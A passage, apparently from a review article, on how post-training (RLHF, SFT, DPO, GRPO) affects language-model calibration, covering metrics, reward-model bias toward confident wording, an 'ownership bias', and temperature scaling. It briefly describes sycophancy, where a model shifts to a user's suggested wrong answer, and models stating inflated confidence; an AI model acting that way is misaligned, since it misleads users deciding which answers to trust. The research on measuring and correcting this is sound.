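| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |

Giving every answer a confidence of 0.66, the overall accuracy, produces a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the original confidences, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check.

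ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If 32 of the 40 answers at confidence 0.6 had been right, the model would be 0.2 too cautious on that group and 0.2 too confident on the other. The ECE would be 0.20 with two bins but only 0.04 with a single bin, because the errors would mostly cancel. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while others use ten bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are often not comparable.

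Brier scores are hard to compare across tasks because they also depend on how difficult the tasks are. A weak model that solves 2% of programming problems and always reports 2% confidence scores 0.02, which looks excellent.

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence values, so a model can score well even when those values are badly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict which questions it could answer, using only trivia questions. Its predictions had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 compared with 0.864) but a worse Brier score (0.194 compared with 0.151). When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, the Brier score on arithmetic improved to 0.042, while the AUROC, already high, rose only to 0.987.

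Training can improve some measures of confidence while worsening others. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded models for accurate stated confidence improved ECE and the Brier score but worsened AUROC. The models used only a few distinct confidence values for each question, so they had little opportunity to learn finer distinctions.

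All three measures require someone to mark each answer right or wrong. That is simple for a math problem but not for an essay.

### The first tests of RLHF models

The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured the probability it gave to each of the answer letters A, B, C and D. The base model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was much worse after post-training.

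RLHF made the model's token confidence less reliable without making its answers worse overall. It left the model's average exam score unchanged and greatly improved its score on TruthfulQA.

OpenAI's diagrams include all four options for each question, not only the model's first choice. Averaging the error over all four can make overconfidence look milder. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and the first choice is right 70% of the time. Its confidence in the first choice is 0.27 too high. If the other options are each right 10% of the time, their probabilities are each 0.09 too low, and the average error over all four is 0.135.

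The diagrams also can't show which part of post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. OpenAI disclosed few details of the training, but the reward did not come only from human preferences. For safety, OpenAI also used versions of GPT-4 that classified answers according to a written rubric.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar effect a year earlier. Their base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and larger models were generally better calibrated. In a quick experiment, they also tested models they had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting one number, the temperature, largely fixed the problem on three tests.

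Temperature controls how concentrated a model's probabilities are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The researchers used T = 2.5 on all three tests. With two options, this turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.86 and 0.14. Adjusting the temperature never changes which option is most likely, so it can't add knowledge. Since a single temperature worked for all three tests, RLHF seems to have made the model generally more confident while preserving much of the information in its probabilities.

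The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix. OpenAI did not report trying a temperature change on GPT-4, so the two results don't show whether it would have fixed GPT-4's calibration.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Most users of ChatGPT and similar products could not see token probabilities, so *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's stated confidence could be used instead. The study used five models trained with RLHF and three sets of factual questions: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 science questions from SciQ and all of TruthfulQA. No model received extra training in stating its confidence.

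The researchers compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers per question. They used this agreement to estimate what they called the model's conditional probabilities, because several developers didn't provide token probabilities. In a separate test on Llama 2 70B, for which token probabilities were available, they found that RLHF had generally made those probabilities less well calibrated.

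The table gives the results for SciQ. In the version with four guesses, the model listed four answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one. Selective accuracy, for which higher is better, summarizes how accurate a model is when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, over all possible confidence cutoffs.

| Model | ECE, sample agreement | ECE, stated, one guess | ECE, stated, four guesses | Selective accuracy, sample agreement | Selective accuracy, stated, four guesses |
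|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Asking for one guess and a confidence score made little difference for the GPT models and was slightly worse than sample agreement for the Claude models. Asking for four guesses cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by at least 60% for every model except Claude 1. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

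However, stated confidence was no better than sample agreement at identifying which answers to trust, and for three models it was clearly worse. Part of this gap may arise because the most common of ten sampled answers can be more accurate than a single response. Still, the results suggest that asking for four guesses mostly lowered the stated confidence. When a model has to divide its probability among several answers, its highest probability tends to fall, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if ranking its answers by confidence separates right from wrong no better than before.

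Calibration also depended on the questions. On TriviaQA, one guess cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.078 to 0.024. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the ECE for sample agreement was above 0.4 for all five models, and with four guesses it was still between 0.198 and 0.372. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in every sample and also state high confidence in it.

Tian and colleagues also had models choose from a list of phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They first converted the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people, which gave GPT-4 an ECE of 0.148 on SciQ. They then replaced each number with GPT-4's actual accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions, and the ECE fell to 0.028. GPT-4's choice of phrase was informative about its accuracy, but the probabilities differed somewhat from those people attach to the same phrases.

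The researchers sampled each model with its developer's default settings, which for Claude excluded the less likely tokens. Excluding them tends to make samples agree more often than samples from the full distribution would, so the settings may have caused some of Claude's apparent overconfidence.

The study is good evidence that models retain confidence information after RLHF and that users can access it. It doesn't show that RLHF improves stated confidence, because it didn't compare the models' stated confidence before and after training.

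### The starting model and the training data

OpenAI's diagrams compare GPT-4 before and after all of its post-training, so they don't show which stage worsens calibration. To find out, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured token confidence at each stage in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They started with LLaMA-7B, an open base model, and applied SFT and then PPO. They tested each version on ordinary text prediction, on recalling names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU.

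SFT caused most of the increase in ECE. The increase was largest with Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, and smaller with OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers. It usually grew with each pass through the data. RLHF then caused no significant further increase, even after three passes.

This result is a counterexample to the idea that RLHF always harms calibration, but the RLHF was mild. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They had found that LoRA limits the harm from SFT, so it may have limited the harm from RLHF too. The policy also started from the Alpaca version, whose calibration had already suffered, and the preference data came from GPT-4's rankings rather than people's. The experiment doesn't show how a longer run that trained all the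 parameters and used human labels would affect calibration.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions can significantly degrade calibration on other tasks.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. The data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples in which the model judged its own answers. The average ECE was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO, and the AUROC was 0.879 after SFT and 0.809 after GRPO. DPO showed a pattern similar to GRPO's. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), SFT also improved calibration, while GRPO made the model about 3% more accurate than SFT did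 but left its confidence almost unchanged.

The training data can explain much of this conflict. In both of the newer experiments, SFT trained the model to give correct answers to the same kind of question it was later tested on. The loss then favors probabilities that match how often each answer is right, just as text prediction favors calibration on the next token. Training on general instructions mostly teaches a model to write like an assistant and does little to directly encourage accurate probabilities on exam questions.

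The starting model matters too. OpenAI, Kadavath and Zhu began with base models, which were well calibrated in at least some of their tests, so their calibration had room to get worse. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning. The starting model in the *Balancing* paper already gave most of its answers a confidence close to 1, so further training could hardly make it more confident.

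From such a starting point, reinforcement learning can even lower the ECE. GRPO did so slightly in *Know When You're Wrong*, because the model became more accurate. For example, if a model's confidence is always 0.95 and its accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.80, its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.15, even though its confidence still can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Finally, measured confidence and calibration depend on the task and its format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options on MMLU with "none of the above", even their largest base model became much less accurate and less well calibrated, partly because it chose that option too rarely. Zhu and colleagues tested base models of different sizes on MMLU and found that all of them scored only slightly above chance, but the larger ones had a lower ECE because they were less confident. A model that can't do a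 test can therefore still be well calibrated on it if its confidence is low enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their own earlier finding that, in a chat format, instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

### Before, during and after reasoning

A reasoning model adds another choice, because it can write thousands of tokens before its answer, each with its own probability. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, tested whether it matters when researchers read the confidence. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same collection of math problems:

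- **SFT:** the model imitated correct solutions from a larger teacher model.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model practiced with GRPO and earned a reward for each correct final answer.
- **Distillation:** the model wrote its own solutions, and the teacher supplied target probabilities for every token.

The researchers measured confidence at each point as the average of −log p over the k most likely next tokens. This score is higher when the distribution is more concentrated. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, because the second token is so unlikely. The score isn't a probability, so they could not calculate an ECE from it and instead measured how useful it was for ranking problems and solutions.

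Before the model began reasoning, they used the score for the first token to predict whether its most common answer over many attempts would be correct. After it finished reasoning, they averaged the score over each complete solution. They then compared a vote among all the solutions with a vote among the 10% with the highest confidence. The table shows averages over four math tests.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
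|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was misleading before it reasoned but the most useful of all once it had finished. Early in a solution, the distilled model was more confident when it was heading toward a right answer than a wrong one, but later it became more confident in its wrong solutions.

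The SFT version gained the most when the researchers stopped solutions whose confidence dropped below a threshold. With 30% of the usual number of tokens, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9%, and the distilled version's rose from 20.8% to 26.5%. The reinforcement learning version improved from 21.6% to 25.1% with half the tokens, but only to 22.9% with 30%. Its right and wrong solutions look almost the same at the beginning, so stopping early discards many correct ones.

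The first-token score has an AUROC of 0.320, the furthest from 0.5 in the table. The score therefore helps predict which problems the model will solve, but the model was more likely to fail on those where it seemed more confident. It is unclear how much this shows about the model's ability to judge difficulty, because a first-token score may mostly reflect how predictably the model opens its solutions.

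Voting with a tenth of the solutions can lower accuracy by itself, which may account for part of the loss after SFT and distillation. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few of them can change the score considerably. The study covers only one 7-billion-parameter model, math problems, and rewards based on checked answers rather than human preferences. It is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, but it shows that the same model can look well or poorly calibrated depending on when researchers measure its confidence.

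### What is known about current models

Developers of the leading models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. All of them gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The review was an illustration, not a complete survey, so there may be exceptions. Many of the benchmarks already mark answers as right or wrong, so developers would only need a confidence for each answer to calculate ECE or a Brier score.

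The closest thing to a public comparison measures behavior. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets models decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is how often the model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it did not give a fully correct one. It is easier to understand as a guessing rate.

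The rates vary widely between models. In October 2026, they were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its rate of 11% applies to the remaining 42% and amounts to wrong answers on about 5% of all questions. Opus 5.5's scores imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus gives more correct answers, but about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

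The guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't use the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence in each answer and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its guessing rate is 100%, because it declined none of the 40 questions it didn't get right. Another model answers only ten of the 100 questions, with 99% confidence in each answer, and gets five right. It is badly overconfident, but its guessing rate is only about 5%, because it declined 90 of the 95 questions it didn't get right.

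The rate depends heavily on how willing a model is to answer when unsure, and a developer can change that willingness through training or instructions. Many benchmarks encourage guessing because they give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize declining to answer. Under that rule, a well-calibrated model should answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

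Like the LIFT-Bench scores above, these figures come from finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Even the rise from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon could come from changes in text data, size or any stage of post-training. Measuring RLHF's effect would require testing one model immediately before and after that stage, with the same questions and the same confidence signal.

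## Why preference training makes models overconfident

Post-training often raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy, and researchers have offered three main explanations. First, post-training replaces text prediction, which penalizes miscalibration, with reward maximization, which does not. Second, training against a reward can concentrate probability on answers the model already favored, an effect called sharpening. Third, reward models may give higher scores to confident wording. All three could be true at once, but the first two affect token confidence and agreement among samples, while the third mostly affects how sure the model says it is.

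### The change of objective

The text-prediction loss favors calibration on the next token. The reason this should also make whole answers well calibrated is less obvious, since a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a miscalibrated base model would still have an easy way to lower its loss.

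Suppose that on some group of questions the model gives its favorite answer a total probability of 70%, counting every wording, but is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of each of those wordings by 6/7, so that they add up to 60%, and scale up everything else to fill the gap. For a group with confidence c and accuracy a, this change lowers the average loss by

a log(a/c) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − c))

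The expression is a KL divergence, so it is positive unless a and c are equal. Here it is 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They conjecture, without a full proof, that a model trained on vast amounts of text will already have made any such improvement that it can easily learn.

That condition matters because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely in every wording, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on, so it must predict from the question alone how likely it is to answer "Paris". This is easy for a question about a capital city but hard for a math problem that the model works through step by step, because its answer depends on steps it hasn't written yet.

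The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each trivia or math question and measured confidence by how often the answers matched. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned first, they became underconfident on math. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the samples differed from it.

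Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as text prediction and DPO does not. However, the DPO stage also used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

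*Know When You're Wrong* compared training methods on identical data. SFT lowered the starting model's ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO left the model's confidence less reliable than SFT did. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) varied the reward in reinforcement learning. Three small models became most overconfident when the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, while rewards based on the Brier score produced well-calibrated models. Whether reinforcement learning causes overconfidence therefore depends on whether the reward penalizes miscalibration.

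The change of objective can't explain everything, though. *The Alignment Paradox* followed the Tülu 3 model through its training stages on 22,267 trivia questions and counted answers with a confidence of at least 95%:

| Version | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4.1% |
| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8.0% |
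| SFT and DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 11.6% |
| Full release, with RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13.5% |

If this confidence were well calibrated, fewer than 5% of the confident answers would be wrong. The base model meets that standard, but SFT alone nearly doubles its share of wrong answers, even though it uses the same type of loss. This is probably because the loss only favors calibration on text like the training data, and general instructions contain few trivia questions. The paper's exact figures warrant some caution because its tables disagree in places. In one table, post-training lowers Mistral's accuracy on these questions, while in another it raises it.

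### Sharpening

The formula for the KL-penalized optimum, derived earlier, shows how a reward can inflate confidence. With two possible answers, A and B, it reduces to

log( π\*(A) / π\*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + (r_A − r_B) / β

The left side is the log-odds of A after training. It equals the log-odds in the reference model plus the difference in rewards divided by β.

Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 70% and is well calibrated, so A is right 70% of the time. If β = 0.5 and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.39. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 17:1, and the model's confidence in A rises to 94.5%. If the reference model gave each answer 50%, the same reward gap would raise A to 88%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means that 73% of labelers prefer A. A moderate preference can therefore turn a guess into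 a confident answer without making it more likely to be right.

How easily this damage can be repaired depends on how the reward gap varies across questions. If the gap is always c times the reference model's log-odds, training multiplies every log-odds by 1 + c/β, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. Setting the temperature to 1 + c/β afterward restores the original probabilities on every question.

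This holds, for example, if labelers always choose the right answer and the reward model has exactly the same information as the policy. If the policy gives A a 70% chance of being right, the reward model will predict a 70% chance that a labeler prefers A. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap then equals the log-odds of A, so c = 1. With β = 0.5, a temperature of 3 reverses the distortion.

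If the reward gap is the same on every question, no single temperature works. The table compares the two cases for β = 0.5:

| Reference model | Proportional gap: after training | Proportional gap: corrected, T = 3 | Constant gap of 1: after training | Constant gap of 1: corrected, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 66% |
| 70% | 92.7% | 70% | 94.5% | 72% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 98.5% | 80% |

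When the gap is constant, the correction leaves the model overconfident about its guesses and underconfident about what it knows well. The problem is worse if the reward favors the less likely answer. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, a model that gave A 70% before training will give B 76% afterward, and changing the temperature can't make A its first choice again. Sycophancy can have this effect when a user suggests a wrong answer.

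Rewards for checked answers fall between these cases. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If A has probability p of being right, the expected reward gap is 2p − 1. For p between about 0.2 and 0.8, this is close to half the log-odds, so a single temperature would nearly undo the distortion. At higher confidence, the gap grows much more slowly than the log-odds, and the same temperature would make the model underconfident.

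Some of the evidence looks like a simple temperature change. In Anthropic's early experiment, adjusting a single temperature largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration on three tests, which suggests that the distortion was close to proportional. *Know When You're Wrong* also found confidence bunched near zero and one in open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their confidence was too extreme, with an average ECE of 0.11 to 0.26, but it still helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81.

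Longer training can worsen both calibration and accuracy. The DPO loss has no minimum, because widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer always lowers it further. *The Alignment Paradox* trained a Mistral model for ten passes over the same preference data. Between the first pass and the tenth, the model's ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The model always output its most likely next token, and changing the temperature doesn't change which token that is, so the fall in accuracy means that training did more than sharpen the probabilities.

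The researchers repeated the run with a limit on how far the gap could grow. Accuracy stayed at 47.6%, and ECE rose only to 0.363. Widening the gap is therefore one cause of the overconfidence, but the limit did not remove all of it.

Sharpening especially harms confidence estimates based on repeated samples. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 99% and its answer to another 99.9%, ten samples will usually agree in both cases and won't show the difference. This may be why *The Alignment Paradox* found that a measure of disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for post-trained ones. Token probabilities may still contain information that a handful of samples misses.

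### A taste for confident wording

Sharpening would occur even if the reward model ignored tone. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested whether tone also affects the reward. They used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to questions about capital cities, written with 30 common phrasings. Hedges such as "I think it's" scored lowest, averaging −1.86, while expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain it's" averaged 0.82 and plain statements averaged 4.03.

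The researchers then looked for the same bias in the preference data used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. When only one answer in a pair hedged, people chose it 9% less often than the plain one. This effect is small compared with the reward model's. In the Bradley-Terry model, its score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means a 99.7% chance that a labeler prefers the plain one. The reward model may have exaggerated a mild preference. Hedging may also bother people more in a one-line answer about a capital city than in the longer texts that make up most preference data.

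The models' own language also shifted toward certainty. Zhou and colleagues asked several versions of GPT-3 to answer exam questions and say how certain they were. The base and SFT versions hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the opposite.

In an experiment with trivia questions, people relied on answers that didn't state a confidence level nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. When an answer hedged, they chose to look up the answer themselves about 90% of the time. Training a model not to hedge can therefore make users trust it more, even if it never says it is confident.

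Labelers may favor or penalize hedging, depending on who they are and what instructions they get, so a result from one reward model may not apply to another. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's labelers to reward honest uncertainty, and the model hedged too much.

### Changing the reward to test the cause

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence more directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and gave each answer a random confidence score out of 10, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low.

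In one comparison, both answers were identical except for the confidence score. The reward models consistently preferred high confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. An unbiased reward model should prefer high confidence only on good answers. When the researchers gave the worse answer of a pair high confidence and the better answer low confidence, the reward models preferred the worse answer much more often than before. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias in its implicit reward.

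This shows that the bias exists, but not that it makes policies overconfident. Leng and colleagues therefore changed the reward in two ways and trained new policies.

The first method, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. For each pair in a preference dataset, the researchers made versions of both answers with high and low confidence scores, then continued training the reward model with the loss

−log σ( R(better, high) − R(better, low) ) − log σ( R(worse, low) − R(worse, high) )

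where R is the reward and "high" and "low" refer to the added confidence. The first term teaches the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer, and the second teaches it to prefer low confidence on the worse one. PPO then uses the corrected reward model as usual.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, scores what remains and calculates

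r = r₀ + w (r₀ − m)(s − 0.5)

where r₀ is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, s is the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.1 if it states 0.1. For an answer that scores 0.5, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.9.

The researchers trained two models with each method and asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. As a control, they also trained on these prompts with the original reward. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the models answered directly, averaged over six tests of math, science, common sense and other knowledge:

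| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.426 | 0.396 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.459 | 0.411 |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.327 |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.353 |

The control and PPO-M differ only in the reward model, and correcting it lowered the average ECE by about 0.08 for both policies. This is good evidence that the bias contributes to overconfidence. Neither method reduced general quality much. Llama's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

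Ordinary PPO hardly changed the average ECE, although Leng and colleagues say it made calibration worse. The bias apparently hurt calibration mostly when the training prompts asked for confidence scores. This makes sense because a policy that never states its confidence during training gets no reward for exaggerating it.

Both methods lowered the models' stated confidence but made it only slightly more informative. Llama's average AUROC was 0.51 in the control, 0.56 after PPO-M and 0.54 after PPO-C; random confidence would give 0.50. PPO-C's design may be partly responsible. Its reward is linear in stated confidence, so stating 100% earns the most when the expected score is above average, and stating 0% earns the most when it is below. The Brier score, in contrast, is best when stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. The running average also combines scores from different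 prompts, which, as explained earlier, aren't comparable.

The researchers also added the PPO-M terms to the DPO loss and continued training a Mistral model already trained with DPO. Its average ECE fell from 0.395 to 0.264, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Further training with ordinary DPO on the same data lowered ECE to 0.325, so the new terms account for only part of the improvement.

### The conversational format

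People normally use post-trained models in a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's messages from the model's. This format could itself make a model more confident, so Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the chat format and 0.220 with it. Post-training caused most of the increase, and the format added a little.

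The chat format may matter more for open-ended questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the base version of Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors. The post-trained version made 108 without the chat format and 637 with it. The paper attributes most of the overconfidence to the trained weights, but most of this model's additional errors appeared only with the chat format.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call an "ownership bias". They placed the same answer in either the model's own message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, the models were 18 percentage points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. When the models had to choose from phrases such as "low" and "very high", which were then converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so the models had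 not necessarily chosen the answers attributed to them.

Sycophancy would produce the opposite bias, since a sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it is right. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, because one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". When the models stated a percentage, the bias ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

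### Beliefs and choices

One objection is that a post-trained model's token probabilities are no longer meant to express its estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. Suppose a model's evidence gives A a 70% chance of being right and B 30%. A base model that imitates text might answer A 70% of the time. A helpful assistant should answer A every time, because that is its best answer. Its token probability for A will then be close to 100%, even though it still estimates a 70% chance that A is right. On this view, the miscalibration in OpenAI's diagrams is not dishonest.

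A policy that maximizes reward with a small KL penalty coefficient β should nearly always give its best answer, even if its internal estimate of the odds is accurate. A high token probability alone is therefore not evidence that the model is misrepresenting that estimate. A base model's probabilities are predictions about text, so calling them beliefs is a simplification. If most web pages repeat a myth, a base model can predict their text accurately while giving a false claim high probability.

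However, the objection doesn't apply to stated confidence. A statement such as "I am 95% sure" is a claim about the model's reliability, and it is wrong if such answers are right only 70% of the time. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models give a percentage for each answer option on MMLU, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. Three of the four options were wrong, which especially raised the error of models that tend to endorse whatever answer they are given.

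Even these errors aren't necessarily dishonest. To show dishonesty, researchers would need evidence that a model had a more accurate estimate of its chances than the one it stated. The studies above compare confidence with accuracy, so they can't distinguish a model that exaggerates from one that is mistaken about its own accuracy. The distinction matters little to someone using the confidence to decide which answers to check.

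### How far this applies to large current models

For the largest models, the evidence that post-training can harm calibration is stronger than the evidence about why. GPT-4's token confidence became much less reliable after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that many of the post-trained ones were overconfident.

The mathematical point about objectives applies to models of any size, but the experiments that changed the objective while holding the data or the training method fixed used models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. The amount of sharpening in a leading model depends on its rewards, its KL penalty and how long it was trained, and developers rarely publish these details.

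The causal evidence that reward models score confident wording higher comes from 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies and open reward models from 2024 or earlier. The reward models behind the leading products may have the same bias, no bias or the opposite one. The ownership bias has the most direct support in a large commercial model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when it stated its confidence as a percentage, was 11 percentage points more confident in its own answers than in identical answers from a user.

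The confidence that some newer models state is still a poor guide to whether they are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task about judging authors' ages. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between the models, so stated confidence was a better indication of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

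## Methods for restoring calibration

The easiest way to restore a model's calibration is to adjust its output probabilities without retraining it. More involved methods train the model further or change the reward that made it overconfident.

### Adjusting the temperature

The standard adjustment is temperature scaling. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a score, called a logit, for each option. If z_j is the logit of option j, the option's probability at temperature T is

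p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

The temperature adjustment described earlier divides each logit by a number T before the logits are converted to probabilities. A developer runs the model on questions with known answers and picks the T at which its confidence best matches its accuracy. Suppose the logits for four options are 5, 2, 1 and 0. The first option has a probability of 93% at T = 1 and 69% at T = 2. If the model gets about 69% of questions with similar logits right, T = 2 is the better setting.

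Temperature scaling never changes the model's first choice, so its accuracy stays the same. The developer uses the new temperature only to calculate confidence, not to write the answer, so users read the same text as before. That makes the method safe, but it can't help people who see only the text, because it doesn't change statements such as "I am 95% sure".

Ordinary temperature scaling applies one temperature to every question. The T = 2.5 that Anthropic's researchers used in 2022 suited three tests, but the worked example in the previous section shows that no single temperature can correct some distortions. In 2024, Xie and colleagues proposed adaptive temperature scaling, in which a small added network sets a separate temperature for each token based on the model's internal state. Like ordinary temperature scaling, it doesn't change which token is most likely at each position. It requires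 access to the model's internals, whereas ordinary temperature scaling requires only the logits or token probabilities. Both methods need example answers for fitting.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, chose the temperature without labeled answers by using the base model as a guide. Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so the temperature can be set to bring the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's, provided the two models prefer the same answer. If post-training has corrected a mistake, the base model gives the new answer a low probability, and matching that probability makes the post-trained model underconfident. An earlier method, DACA, therefore used only the questions on which the two models agreed.

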